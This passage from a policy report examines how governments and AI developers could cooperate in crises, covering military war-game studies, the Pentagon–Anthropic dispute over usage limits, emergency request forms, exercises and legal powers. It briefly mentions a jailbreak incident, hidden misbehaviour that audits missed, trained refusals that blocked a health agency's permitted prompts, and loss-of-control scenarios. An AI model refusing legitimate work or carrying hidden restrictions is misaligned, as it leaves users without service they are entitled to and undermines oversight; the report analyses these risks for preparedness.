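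War games also lack real stakes, even with human players. But human players bring a fear of nuclear war to the game, and Payne suggests that models may not share the emotions that support the taboo against using nuclear weapons. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) treats simulations as a sign that models may become important in military decision support. The simulations do show that models can write coherent plans, but those plans may still be bad.

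Palantir responds to such worries by saying that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to tportal. Human review would probably catch the most alarming mistakes, such as an unprovoked nuclear threat, but it works less well at high speed. With two thousand targets in 96 hours, a single reviewer working without sleep would have had about 2.9 minutes for each. A large staff could have spent much longer, but the published figures don't include how many people checked each target. Review also does little to catch missing options, because reviewers see only those on the list.

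These results apply only loosely to the systems officials use now. Developers have released newer models since the experiments, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested Grok, the model in Stanley's sworn statement. A military system also has its own instructions, documents and tools, which can change a model's answers. But tests since 2024 have repeatedly found that a model's choice can change when the question is reworded slightly or asked again. Until a ministry has tested its own system, it should assume the system has this weakness.

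### Wider or narrower choices

Some argue that models widen the choice of options because they can go beyond the routines Allison described. A model belongs to no armed service and can combine diplomatic, economic and military steps that separate departments would rarely put in one plan. It can also redraft an option as soon as the facts change.

Jensen and colleagues found some evidence for this. They repeated some questions with "None of the above" added as an option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of responses to the escalation scenarios and 39 per cent in the other areas, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions. In arms control, for example, they proposed cooperating only if the other side met certain terms. However, for 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one of two experts judged the alternative closest to the option the model had chosen most often from the original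 list.

A model can describe an option that officials can't order. In the Cuban missile crisis, it could have described a surgical strike in one paragraph, but Kennedy needed a plan that the Air Force could carry out. Models will write options quickly and in a format that is easy to compare, but someone with current knowledge of the forces still has to check that the options are feasible. If that check takes a day, getting the draft in seconds saves little time.

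Models could also narrow the range of options. The three options that NDTV names from Palantir's demonstration all involve military force. The models in Payne's games never used one class of conciliatory actions, although the rules may explain that. If every department consults the same model, their proposals may leave out the same options, and the minister may mistake the similarity for agreement between independent advisers.

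Whether models narrow the choice in practice depends on how much officials rely on them, which the experiments described here do not show. No officials read the models' advice in Payne's study or in the work by Jensen and colleagues, who list the effect on human decisions as a subject for future research. More people are using Maven, either because they find it useful or because they have orders to use it, but that doesn't mean they defer to it. Still, expert advice can mislead even an attentive decision-maker, as the Air Force's estimate misled Kennedy.

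A ministry could measure how much its staff rely on the model by running exercises in which half the teams write their options before seeing the model's list and half afterwards. If the teams that saw the list first proposed fewer ideas of their own, or more often accepted an error that the organisers had planted, the ministry would know that the model was narrowing their choices. Until the ministry has run such a test, it is probably safer for staff to write their own options first. In the case of the seized ship, this might take ten minutes of the minister's hour.

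## Permission and deployment advice for military use

The minister dealing with the seized ship can ask a model for options only if one is already running on a network approved for classified information and its developer's terms allow the request. Several organisations control these conditions, and some can change their decisions in minutes while others need a year or more. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over Anthropic's terms while American forces were using Claude in a war.

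### What has to be in place

Much of what is public about these arrangements came out in the lawsuit that followed. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

Security approval takes the longest. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. The cloud service that runs the model needs separate approval, and in June 2025 the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified data.

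Developers also depend on intermediaries. Claude reached classified networks through Amazon's top-secret cloud and the software of Palantir, the company behind Maven. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, traces this route to a 2013 deal between Amazon and the intelligence agencies. Anthropic could therefore build on years of other people's work. A rival without such a partner would have had to wait for access, even if its model were better.

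The contract and the usage policy determine what the military may do with a model once it is running. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic had to rely on the military to follow these limits because it could not see or block the military's prompts.

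The model's own safeguards can also delay advice in a crisis. Commercial Claude has filters that can intervene during use. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and they cannot undo that training remotely. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, but an agency that found the same problem in the first week of an epidemic could lose days it needed.

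In the table, "probably" marks an estimate.

| What has to be in place | Who can change it | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance and cloud approval | Government | 18 months for Anthropic's clearance |
| Access through an intermediary | Cloud and software companies, with government approval | Hours to cut off, months to replace |
| Contract terms | Both sides | Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree in about five months |
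| Usage policy and exceptions to it | Developer | Probably minutes for one exception, if someone with authority picks up the phone |
| Filters and monitors around the model | Developer, or whoever runs the system | Probably hours to weeks |
| Refusals trained into the model | Developer, after which the Pentagon tests the result | Probably weeks to months, because the developer has to train a replacement |

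### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic later dated this demand to September in a petition to an appeals court, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

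Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanging emails and draft clauses from 4 December until 4 March. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made agreement harder by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

### A phone call during a missile attack

At one of the meetings, Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical attack on the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December and says the attack involved hypersonic missiles. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, if Claude could stop the missiles. People familiar with the administration's view say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.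 The Philadelphia Inquirer's version dates the meeting to January and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official summed up Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

Anthropic calls this account "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of the contract it proposed would have let its models support missile defence "and similar uses".

Michael has since said under oath, in a statement to the court, that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of the company's red lines. This supports the December date and is some evidence that someone mentioned a phone call. But the passage the court quotes does not mention missiles, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Both sides may be remembering parts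 of the same conversation. Anthropic could have offered to exempt missile defence in the contract and to consider other exceptions by phone, and Michael could have thought that missiles would require a call too.

It matters less than one might think who is right, because permission by phone would be nearly useless in either case. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. Suppose officers need 4 minutes to detect and confirm the launch, the commander needs 3 to decide, and the crew needs 3 to fire an interceptor, which must leave the ground within 18 minutes of the launch. Anthropic's answer then has to fit into what is left:

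4 + answer + 3 + 3 ≤ 18, so answer ≤ 8 minutes

In those 8 minutes an officer has to reach someone at Anthropic with the authority to agree, prove who he is, and describe the attack over a secure line. If he needs 10 minutes because it is three in the morning in San Francisco, the interceptor launches two minutes too late. These figures are invented, except for the flight time, but more generous ones would not help much. OpenAI's rule for its most urgent internal alerts gives its own staff 30 minutes to recognise a false alarm, as long as the missile's entire flight. Hypersonic gliders fly lower than ballistic missiles, so ground radar would probably detect them later.

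Even if Anthropic agreed immediately, that would settle only the contractual question. Anthropic cannot alter a model that it has already delivered, so it could not remove a trained refusal during the call. Engineers also could not connect a language model to a missile defence system and test it in half an hour. They would need to have done that work months earlier, and the lawyers could have settled permission at the same time. If the engineers had finished but the lawyers had not, the contract would not physically stop the commander from using the system. He would presumably fire and leave the legal dispute until afterwards.

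Anthropic's exemption leaves some hard cases open. An automatic system can shoot down a missile without killing a crew, but shooting down the bomber about to launch it kills the people on board. Officers would need to know before an attack whether shooting down the bomber counts as a "similar use" or as lethal autonomous warfare.

### From the Venezuela raid to the blacklist

In early January, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee then asked Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. In Ma (2026), *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Michael says he was alarmed. He wondered what would happen if the software stopped working or refused a request in the next operation, and realised that the Pentagon had no alternative.

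Anthropic has described the question as routine and denies having expressed concern. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the government's records whether the employee was asking about Claude's performance, the law or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to it. Anthropic's lack of access probably contributed to the misunderstanding. A company that can't read its customer's logs may have to ask an intermediary what happened, which gives an intermediary with a valuable contract reason to worry.

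On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions on use. The threats are hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to treat a model as essential to the military if it is too dangerous to use.

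Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3.47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed such a broad ban. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

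Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Michael had approached the company after the Venezuela episode because he wanted a second supplier. Ma reports that he told the podcast he wanted every developer on "the same exact terms". xAI had already agreed to classified use.

OpenAI's deal is puzzling because the company says it contains limits much like those the Pentagon had rejected. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". Amodei told his staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater", but this is weak evidence because he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer. The Pentagon may have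 accepted OpenAI's limits because their wording gives it more discretion, or because it had objected less to the limits than to Anthropic itself.

### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth had in fact made two designations on 3 March under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate one |
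| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin wrote in March that if the Pentagon was worried about security it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Two weeks later the appeals court weighed the harms to each side and found that they favored the government. The court wrote that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while ruling for Anthropic would mean judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

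In August Lin decided that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond. In the memo that was the only analysis behind the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model after delivery, and the government did not dispute this. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in its next model. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that the same concern applies to any developer's model.

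The majority in Washington accepted a version of the government's second worry. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would build in more. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Unlike Lin, they concluded that the designation was a response to the contract dispute and not to Anthropic's public statements. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), they treated the failure to give Anthropic a chance to respond as a harmless error.

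Katsas has a point that the Pentagon's tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, since Anthropic's own audits failed to reveal the misbehaviour behind its hacking incidents. But this is a reason to distrust every developer's model a little, so it is a better argument for keeping more than one available than for excluding the one developer that had openly announced its restrictions.

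On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' military work, but other agencies may use it.

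### How long it took to replace Claude

Agencies could switch Claude off almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's staffing, blocked access on the day of Trump's order. The health department also disabled it, and only afterwards, on Monday 2 March, was telling employees to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's products. On 5 March its chief information officer gave it 180 days, which ran out on 1 September. On 10 September Michael said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". By early October the Pentagon had told the BBC that it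 no longer used Anthropic's products.

In November Michael was a little less categorical. When asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and excluded the tasks that Anthropic prohibits, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos in April. The ban may therefore have removed Claude from planning and intelligence systems while leaving some cyber work with Anthropic in place.

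Seven months is too long for almost any crisis. The war with Iran began soon after the break with Anthropic, and forces kept using Claude in it because they had nothing else ready. Michael was right to call the reliance on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because a single supplier can also go bankrupt, fall behind its rivals or suffer a security breach.

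Having several suppliers solves only part of the problem. If OpenAI's contracts contain the bans it describes, two of the main American developers would object to the same uses. An approved model can also be much less useful than the public version. One official told Vincent that work which took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, because users of GenAI.mil could not build agents or connect a model to their inbox. But Michael, who had an incentive to say the replacement was going well, said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster.

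### Who should decide

The first argument for leaving the decision to the government is accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money, and courts can punish an unlawful order, but nobody elected Amodei. Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do. An officer who must work out during a battle whether a company's lawyers would call a drone autonomous will hesitate or stop using the model. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." If each of four developers had its own list of forbidden uses, the Pentagon would also have to track which model it could use for each part of an operation.

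Michael also argued on CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management software, but that the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons companies. This would be a strong objection to such terms, though Lin's account of the negotiations suggests that Anthropic had narrowed its demands to two by the time the talks broke down.

Anthropic responds that it had never objected to a particular operation and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company may decide what it sells, and the government may buy elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration on AI, told the Washington Post that the Pentagon should simply cancel the contract. This argument is persuasive when another supplier is ready, but less so when the customer is about to go to war and needs seven months to switch. The Pentagon had, however, chosen to depend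 on one model.

Amodei's main argument for the ban on autonomous weapons is that Claude is not reliable enough. That makes the ban deployment advice written into a contract, and the developer may well know more about Claude's reliability than anyone else. In an email of 15 January, he told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Suppose a model picks the wrong target once in 500 cases. An analyst who checks every answer against recent photographs might find that acceptable. A weapon that fired without a check at 2,000 targets, the number American forces attacked in 96 hours in Iran, would hit about four wrong ones.

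Amodei's advice was incomplete by the five usability tests. The passages the court quotes from his emails include no error rate, no comparison with a tired human analyst, and no result that would show a later model was good enough. Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns, but that is not evidence that their models were better. The two sides could have settled some of their disagreement by testing, since the Pentagon already ran its own evaluations of Claude.

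The ban on mass surveillance is different because better models would make the problem worse. Amodei worries that AI can combine scattered information about Americans in ways that existing law did not foresee, so allowing any "lawful" use permits too much. He may be right about the law, but a contract with one company is a poor way to fix it, because the Pentagon can buy another model, as it did. Albergotti cites an argument from Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set such terms instead of leaving them to "bilateral haggling" between a secretary and a chief executive.

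On reliability, it seems best for the developer to state its advice with numbers and for the government to run its own tests, then make the final decision in writing. A developer that still objects can decline the contract if it does so early enough for the government to find another supplier. Neither Hegseth nor Amodei should decide questions of surveillance.

### Advice about a use the developer cannot see

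In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part in the missile strike that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab during the first wave of attacks. He said that if it had, the use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

The first remark is probably true, since Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts. A developer in that position also cannot learn from the mistake. If Claude had treated an old photograph as current, Anthropic would want to know whether the photograph had a date, whether Claude mentioned the date, and whether the person reviewing the target saw the warning. Anthropic could use the answers to improve its advice to every other user within days.

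The second remark shows how little a usage policy covers. Anthropic's two red lines ban certain kinds of use, and a person who approves a target based on bad information is not using an autonomous weapon. A model can therefore help kill the wrong people without anyone breaking the contract. "Do not rely on the model's identification of a building if the newest image is more than a month old" would be more useful to a targeting officer than either ban, if the developer had tests to support the one-month limit.

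A developer can prepare this kind of advice without seeing secrets. It can test how often a model overlooks an old date, misreads a dialect or invents a detail, and tell the military which checks reduce these errors. It can also compare a new version with the previous one and warn customers about anything that got worse. In the Pentagon's case, officials and cloud companies test each model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic responds to the questions and complaints they pass on.

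A developer cannot tell officials how well the model works on their classified material, whether an intermediary's software has changed what the model sees, or whether officers have stopped checking its answers. The Pentagon and Palantir hold that information, so when officials ask an urgent question during an operation, the developer can at best describe how the model behaved in similar tests and say how different the real situation might be.

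Officials could share some of this information without giving the company a view of live operations. Claude Gov already records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and Anthropic's clearance would allow suitable employees to study a report on a single failure. Sharing worked in a civilian setting in 2025, when Anthropic heard about a public health agency's refused prompts and helped fix them. The Pentagon has a harder choice, because Anthropic learns something from every report about how the military uses its model and may object more as a result.

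## What governments can arrange before a crisis

When OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, its email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for the public. White House officials heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak when Amazon's chief executive brought it up on a call about something else. Nobody had planned either route. A telephone number both sides knew would have worked better and cost very little.

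### People who can answer

The emergency phone number should reach a named person at the developer, and another in the government, at any hour. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours each, since a week has 168 hours. The person at the developer needs the authority to wake engineers and send a provisional answer. Otherwise, the government will still have to wait while that person seeks approval within the company.

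There is some evidence that such contacts help. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, credits informal coordination between technical experts for the response to WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked computers around the world and demanded payment. It contrasts this with COVID-19, when governments mostly improvised. But WannaCry was a much smaller crisis, which may partly explain the better response.

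CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested using the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, as a contact point for security agencies. A single contact for the whole industry would be convenient when nobody knows whose model is responsible, but it would be a poor channel for secrets because the Forum's members compete with one another.

Some questions contain intelligence that only people with a security clearance may read. Clearing a few of the developer's engineers in advance removes that obstacle, but the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic, and each additional cleared person increases the risk of a leak. According to CSET, the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons already does classified testing of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. That work follows a planned schedule, so it is weak evidence that a developer could handle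 an urgent classified request. Officials can often avoid the need for clearances by removing the intelligence source from the question and keeping the technical facts, though this takes practice.

### A one-page request

If officials ask a developer "What can you do about this?", it will probably reply with whatever it has already written. A form for requests and replies, agreed in advance, requires officials to state the decision they face and lets them compare the developer's options. Drafting one might take a few days, plus some training. There is little evidence that such forms work. An agreement on how to interpret the well's pressure helped during the Macondo oil spill, but that is one case from another industry.

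Suppose that at 5 pm someone starts changing doses in a country's electronic prescription system. Hospital machines will start packing the next day's medicines at 11 pm. At 6.15 pm, the national cyber agency sends this request.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | The health minister will decide at 8 pm whether to shut the prescription system. Reply by 7.30 pm. Any step must take effect by 10.30 pm |
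| Known facts | Confirmed: someone has used stolen passwords to change 212 prescriptions at nine hospitals. Likely: AI agents are making the changes with your model, through a reseller. Unknown: how many accounts they have, and whether they are still active |
| Options wanted | At least three, including doing nothing. One must leave other customers' service alone. List the steps and the time each takes |
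| Confidence | For each option, the chance that the changes stop by 10.30 pm, as a range, with your evidence. Write "don't know" where you don't |
| Side effects | Who loses service and for how long, naming any hospitals or emergency services. Any records that the step would destroy |
| Who can execute | Name and number of the person who can order each step, at your company and at the reseller |
| Way back | What would show that the step was a mistake, and how long it takes to reverse |
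| Handling | This request contains no secrets, so show it to any engineer who can help. Send facts as you confirm them. We will treat your reply as provisional |

The times leave half an hour before the machines start. In a good reply, the developer might offer to suspend 14 accounts by 8.20 pm, with a 60 to 80 per cent chance of stopping the changes. It might also offer to cut off the reseller by 8.45 pm, with an 85 to 95 per cent chance, but 3,000 other customers, including two ambulance services, would lose service. The minister could order the suspension at 8 pm and tell the developer to have the cut-off ready for 9 pm in case the changes continue. That would leave an hour to warn the ambulance services.

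The form cannot improve a bad estimate. Developers might also invent a number to fill an empty box, so "don't know" has to be an acceptable answer. Lawyers may object to putting any estimate in writing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European code of practice addresses a similar worry about incident reports by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A government could put the same statement on its form, though a court might disregard it unless it were backed by a statute.

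### Exercises that can fail

In a joint exercise, officials and a developer work through an invented crisis together. They might discover that nobody at the reseller answers the phone, or that two ministries each think the other is in charge. This mainly takes a day of senior people's time. CSET reports that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA runs with private companies, has held discussion exercises on AI and hacking. The experts Wilkinson and colleagues interviewed also recommend exercises. Neither source measures whether the participants later did better in a real emergency.

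The usual objection is that exercises create false assurance. The developer knows the date and sends its best team, and the organisers choose a scenario that suits the plan. OpenAI had a rule and an automatic mechanism for halting a dangerous run, but the mechanism failed in September. A government can also rehearse for the wrong emergency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19.

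This is a good reason to make exercises harder. An official could ring the developer's number without warning at 3 am on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone with authority. The developer could actually remove the tools from a test account instead of describing how it would. Even then, a few drills give only a rough estimate of reliability. A developer that meets the deadline in nine drills out of ten might have a true success rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

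### Outside testers and second suppliers

AI security institutes test models so that governments don't have to rely on developers' evaluations of their own models. AISI's quick test of Mythos Preview, for example, gave officials a success rate that did not come from Anthropic. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give these institutes a formal role in crises and place their staff close to political leaders. The institutes already know the models and have agreements with developers, so expanding their role seems cheaper than founding a new body.

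Preparing for a crisis takes money. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that Britain gives AISI roughly ten times what the United States gives its counterpart, CAISI, and that private salaries can exceed government pay by orders of magnitude. It proposes a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call in during an emergency. British governments have made hiring researchers from the leading companies one of AISI's performance targets.

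Recruiting from industry brings in knowledge but also some risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. A tester who hopes to return to a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, and so may an institute that relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring a waiting period before staff rejoin a company and by giving the institute a legal right of access, although a long waiting period would put off some of the best candidates.

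An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer, with access to its staff and records. METR did temporary work of this kind at OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator already in place when a crisis begins would know which records exist. At Macondo, the government's scientists took weeks to learn this. But both of METR's investigations examined past events, so they are only indirect evidence of how quickly an evaluator could help in a crisis. Both companies also limited what METR could examine or publish. For an evaluator to help a minister, the contract has to let the evaluator answer a named official without the company's approval. The developer will reasonably worry about leaks, since the evaluator can see how it builds its models. Limiting the evaluator's answers to the incident would partly address that concern.

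A second supplier protects officials against a refusal, an outage or a dispute like the one after which the Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude. The government has to pay for a second set of approvals and tests. It also has to give the second model some of the routine work so that staff know how to use it when the first becomes unavailable.

### Deciding what to buy first

No government will do all of this at once. Mengesha, who criticised safety frameworks for assuming that prevention will succeed, has since worked with Collins and others on a way to set priorities. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and damage, then prepare for the highest-ranked. Britain's national security assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those rated less likely than once in 100,000 years. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of a new kind of AI accident that precisely.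 With capability-based planning, which defence ministries have used for decades, governments instead work out what they must be able to do across many different futures.

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a library of 28 scenarios (one of the paper's charts shows 29) in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Each class varies along three two-way distinctions, which give eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the distinctions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the ability to cause it, and whether a human approves the decisive step. Choosing scenarios this way guards against lists dominated by one kind of threat, such as the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American plan, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

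A capability in this method combines a function with a target. "Contain" and "deployment" together mean being able to cut off a model that customers are using. Raters take each capability through each scenario and ask three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Is the capability applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it deployable, meaning that a competent government could use it in time without special preparation?
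- Is it necessary, meaning that the response fails without it?

They then score its effectiveness and its side effects, each from 1 to 3. A decision rule turns the scores into priorities by counting the scenarios in which a capability passes.

| Decision rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | it is applicable, at least partly effective, and has no severe side effects |
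| Decisive only | it has the top score for effectiveness and no severe side effects |
| Do no harm | it is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | it is necessary and at least partly effective |
| Worst case | it is necessary and at least partly effective, and the scenario threatens human existence |

An example with invented scores shows how the ranking of two capabilities can depend on the rule used to compare them. A round-the-clock contact is partly effective in 20 of the 28 scenarios and costs only money. A power to shut down a model is fully effective in 8 scenarios but does significant harm to the model's users. The contact scores higher under "no regret", with 71 per cent against 29, while the shutdown power scores higher under "decisive only", with 29 per cent against zero. Seeing both results can help officials who disagree about which capability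 to buy recognise that they are applying different rules.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was "decisive only", under which cutting off a deployed model ranked first, passing in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent. The team rated 13 capabilities, and governments mostly could not improvise 12 of them in time. The gap between what scenarios required and what an unprepared government could do was 62 per cent for loss of control and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do some of the work.

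These results are provisional. The team did its own rating and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full set would require 1,820 assessments (65 × 28) from every rater. Where no state has ever acted, the scores are informed guesses. The method also doesn't account for what a particular country already has or when it should act. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat their ranking as tentative, and officials should too. Their recommendations include naming a lead body for each type of crisis and checking which working contacts with developers and allies exist. Both steps require few resources, and other sources support them. A lead body might have got the Medicare email to Australia's prime minister sooner.

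### Plans on the shelf, capacity and phases

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance. Negotiators had a full draft of limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Such a draft needs a fixed core, parts that officials can add or drop to suit the crisis, and an existing body to enforce it. It would probably help more with what governments agree in the months after an AI disaster than with what a minister orders on the first night.

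Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend generously on information, testing and staff, so that they can regulate competently if they ever need to. They argue that the stakes are so high that this spending is worthwhile even if there is a 95 per cent chance of wasting it. That reasoning would justify almost any purchase, so it does not help a finance ministry choose between a reserve corps and a larger testing institute, which is the choice the scenario method was designed for.

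China has gone furthest in putting AI into its ordinary emergency system. Zhang and colleagues report that its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They divide a company's work into preparing, watching for early signs, responding, and recovering, the same four phases Chinese authorities have used in natural disasters and epidemics. A Chinese company in an emergency therefore has a standard sequence to follow, which American developers mostly lack.

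China is weaker at the earlier step of deciding what counts as a warning. Most of its rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require companies to test for dangerous capabilities and adopt safety frameworks like those of Western developers. Britain and the United States have better tests, but it is less settled who acts on the results.

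### Powers to demand information or action

When a developer will not cooperate, officials need legal powers. The European Union's AI Act and America's Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, provide very different ones.

| | EU AI Act | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The European Commission can demand documents and other information it needs to assess compliance, and can test a model itself | The government can demand information from industry for national defence. The Biden administration based a proposed AI reporting rule on the Act |
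| Action | The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The president can make companies put defence orders first. Whether he could force a developer to remove a model's limits is untested |
| Main weakness in a crisis | A procedure built for checking compliance, probably too slow for a single night | Wide discretion for the president, under powers that lapse unless Congress renews them |

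The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, so the law already determines part of what a request form must contain. Developers that sign the code of practice also estimate when their models will pass the highest risk level they have defined, which gives authorities time to prepare.

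The American reporting rule never took effect because President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Companies accepted the basic idea when the government consulted them, though some conservatives objected to using a defence law for it. Regular reports would show officials which records they can ask for. They would also put several companies' secrets in one government office, an obvious target for spies, so the office should collect no more than it can protect. Governments also cannot compel a developer to report a fact it has not yet found in its own logs.

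Powers to compel action are more dangerous. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. A government might need to exclude a supplier or force a change to a model in a real emergency, but the Pentagon used or threatened these same measures against Anthropic in a contract dispute. Wilkinson and colleagues would keep emergency powers but require predefined triggers, strict transparency and limits set by judges.

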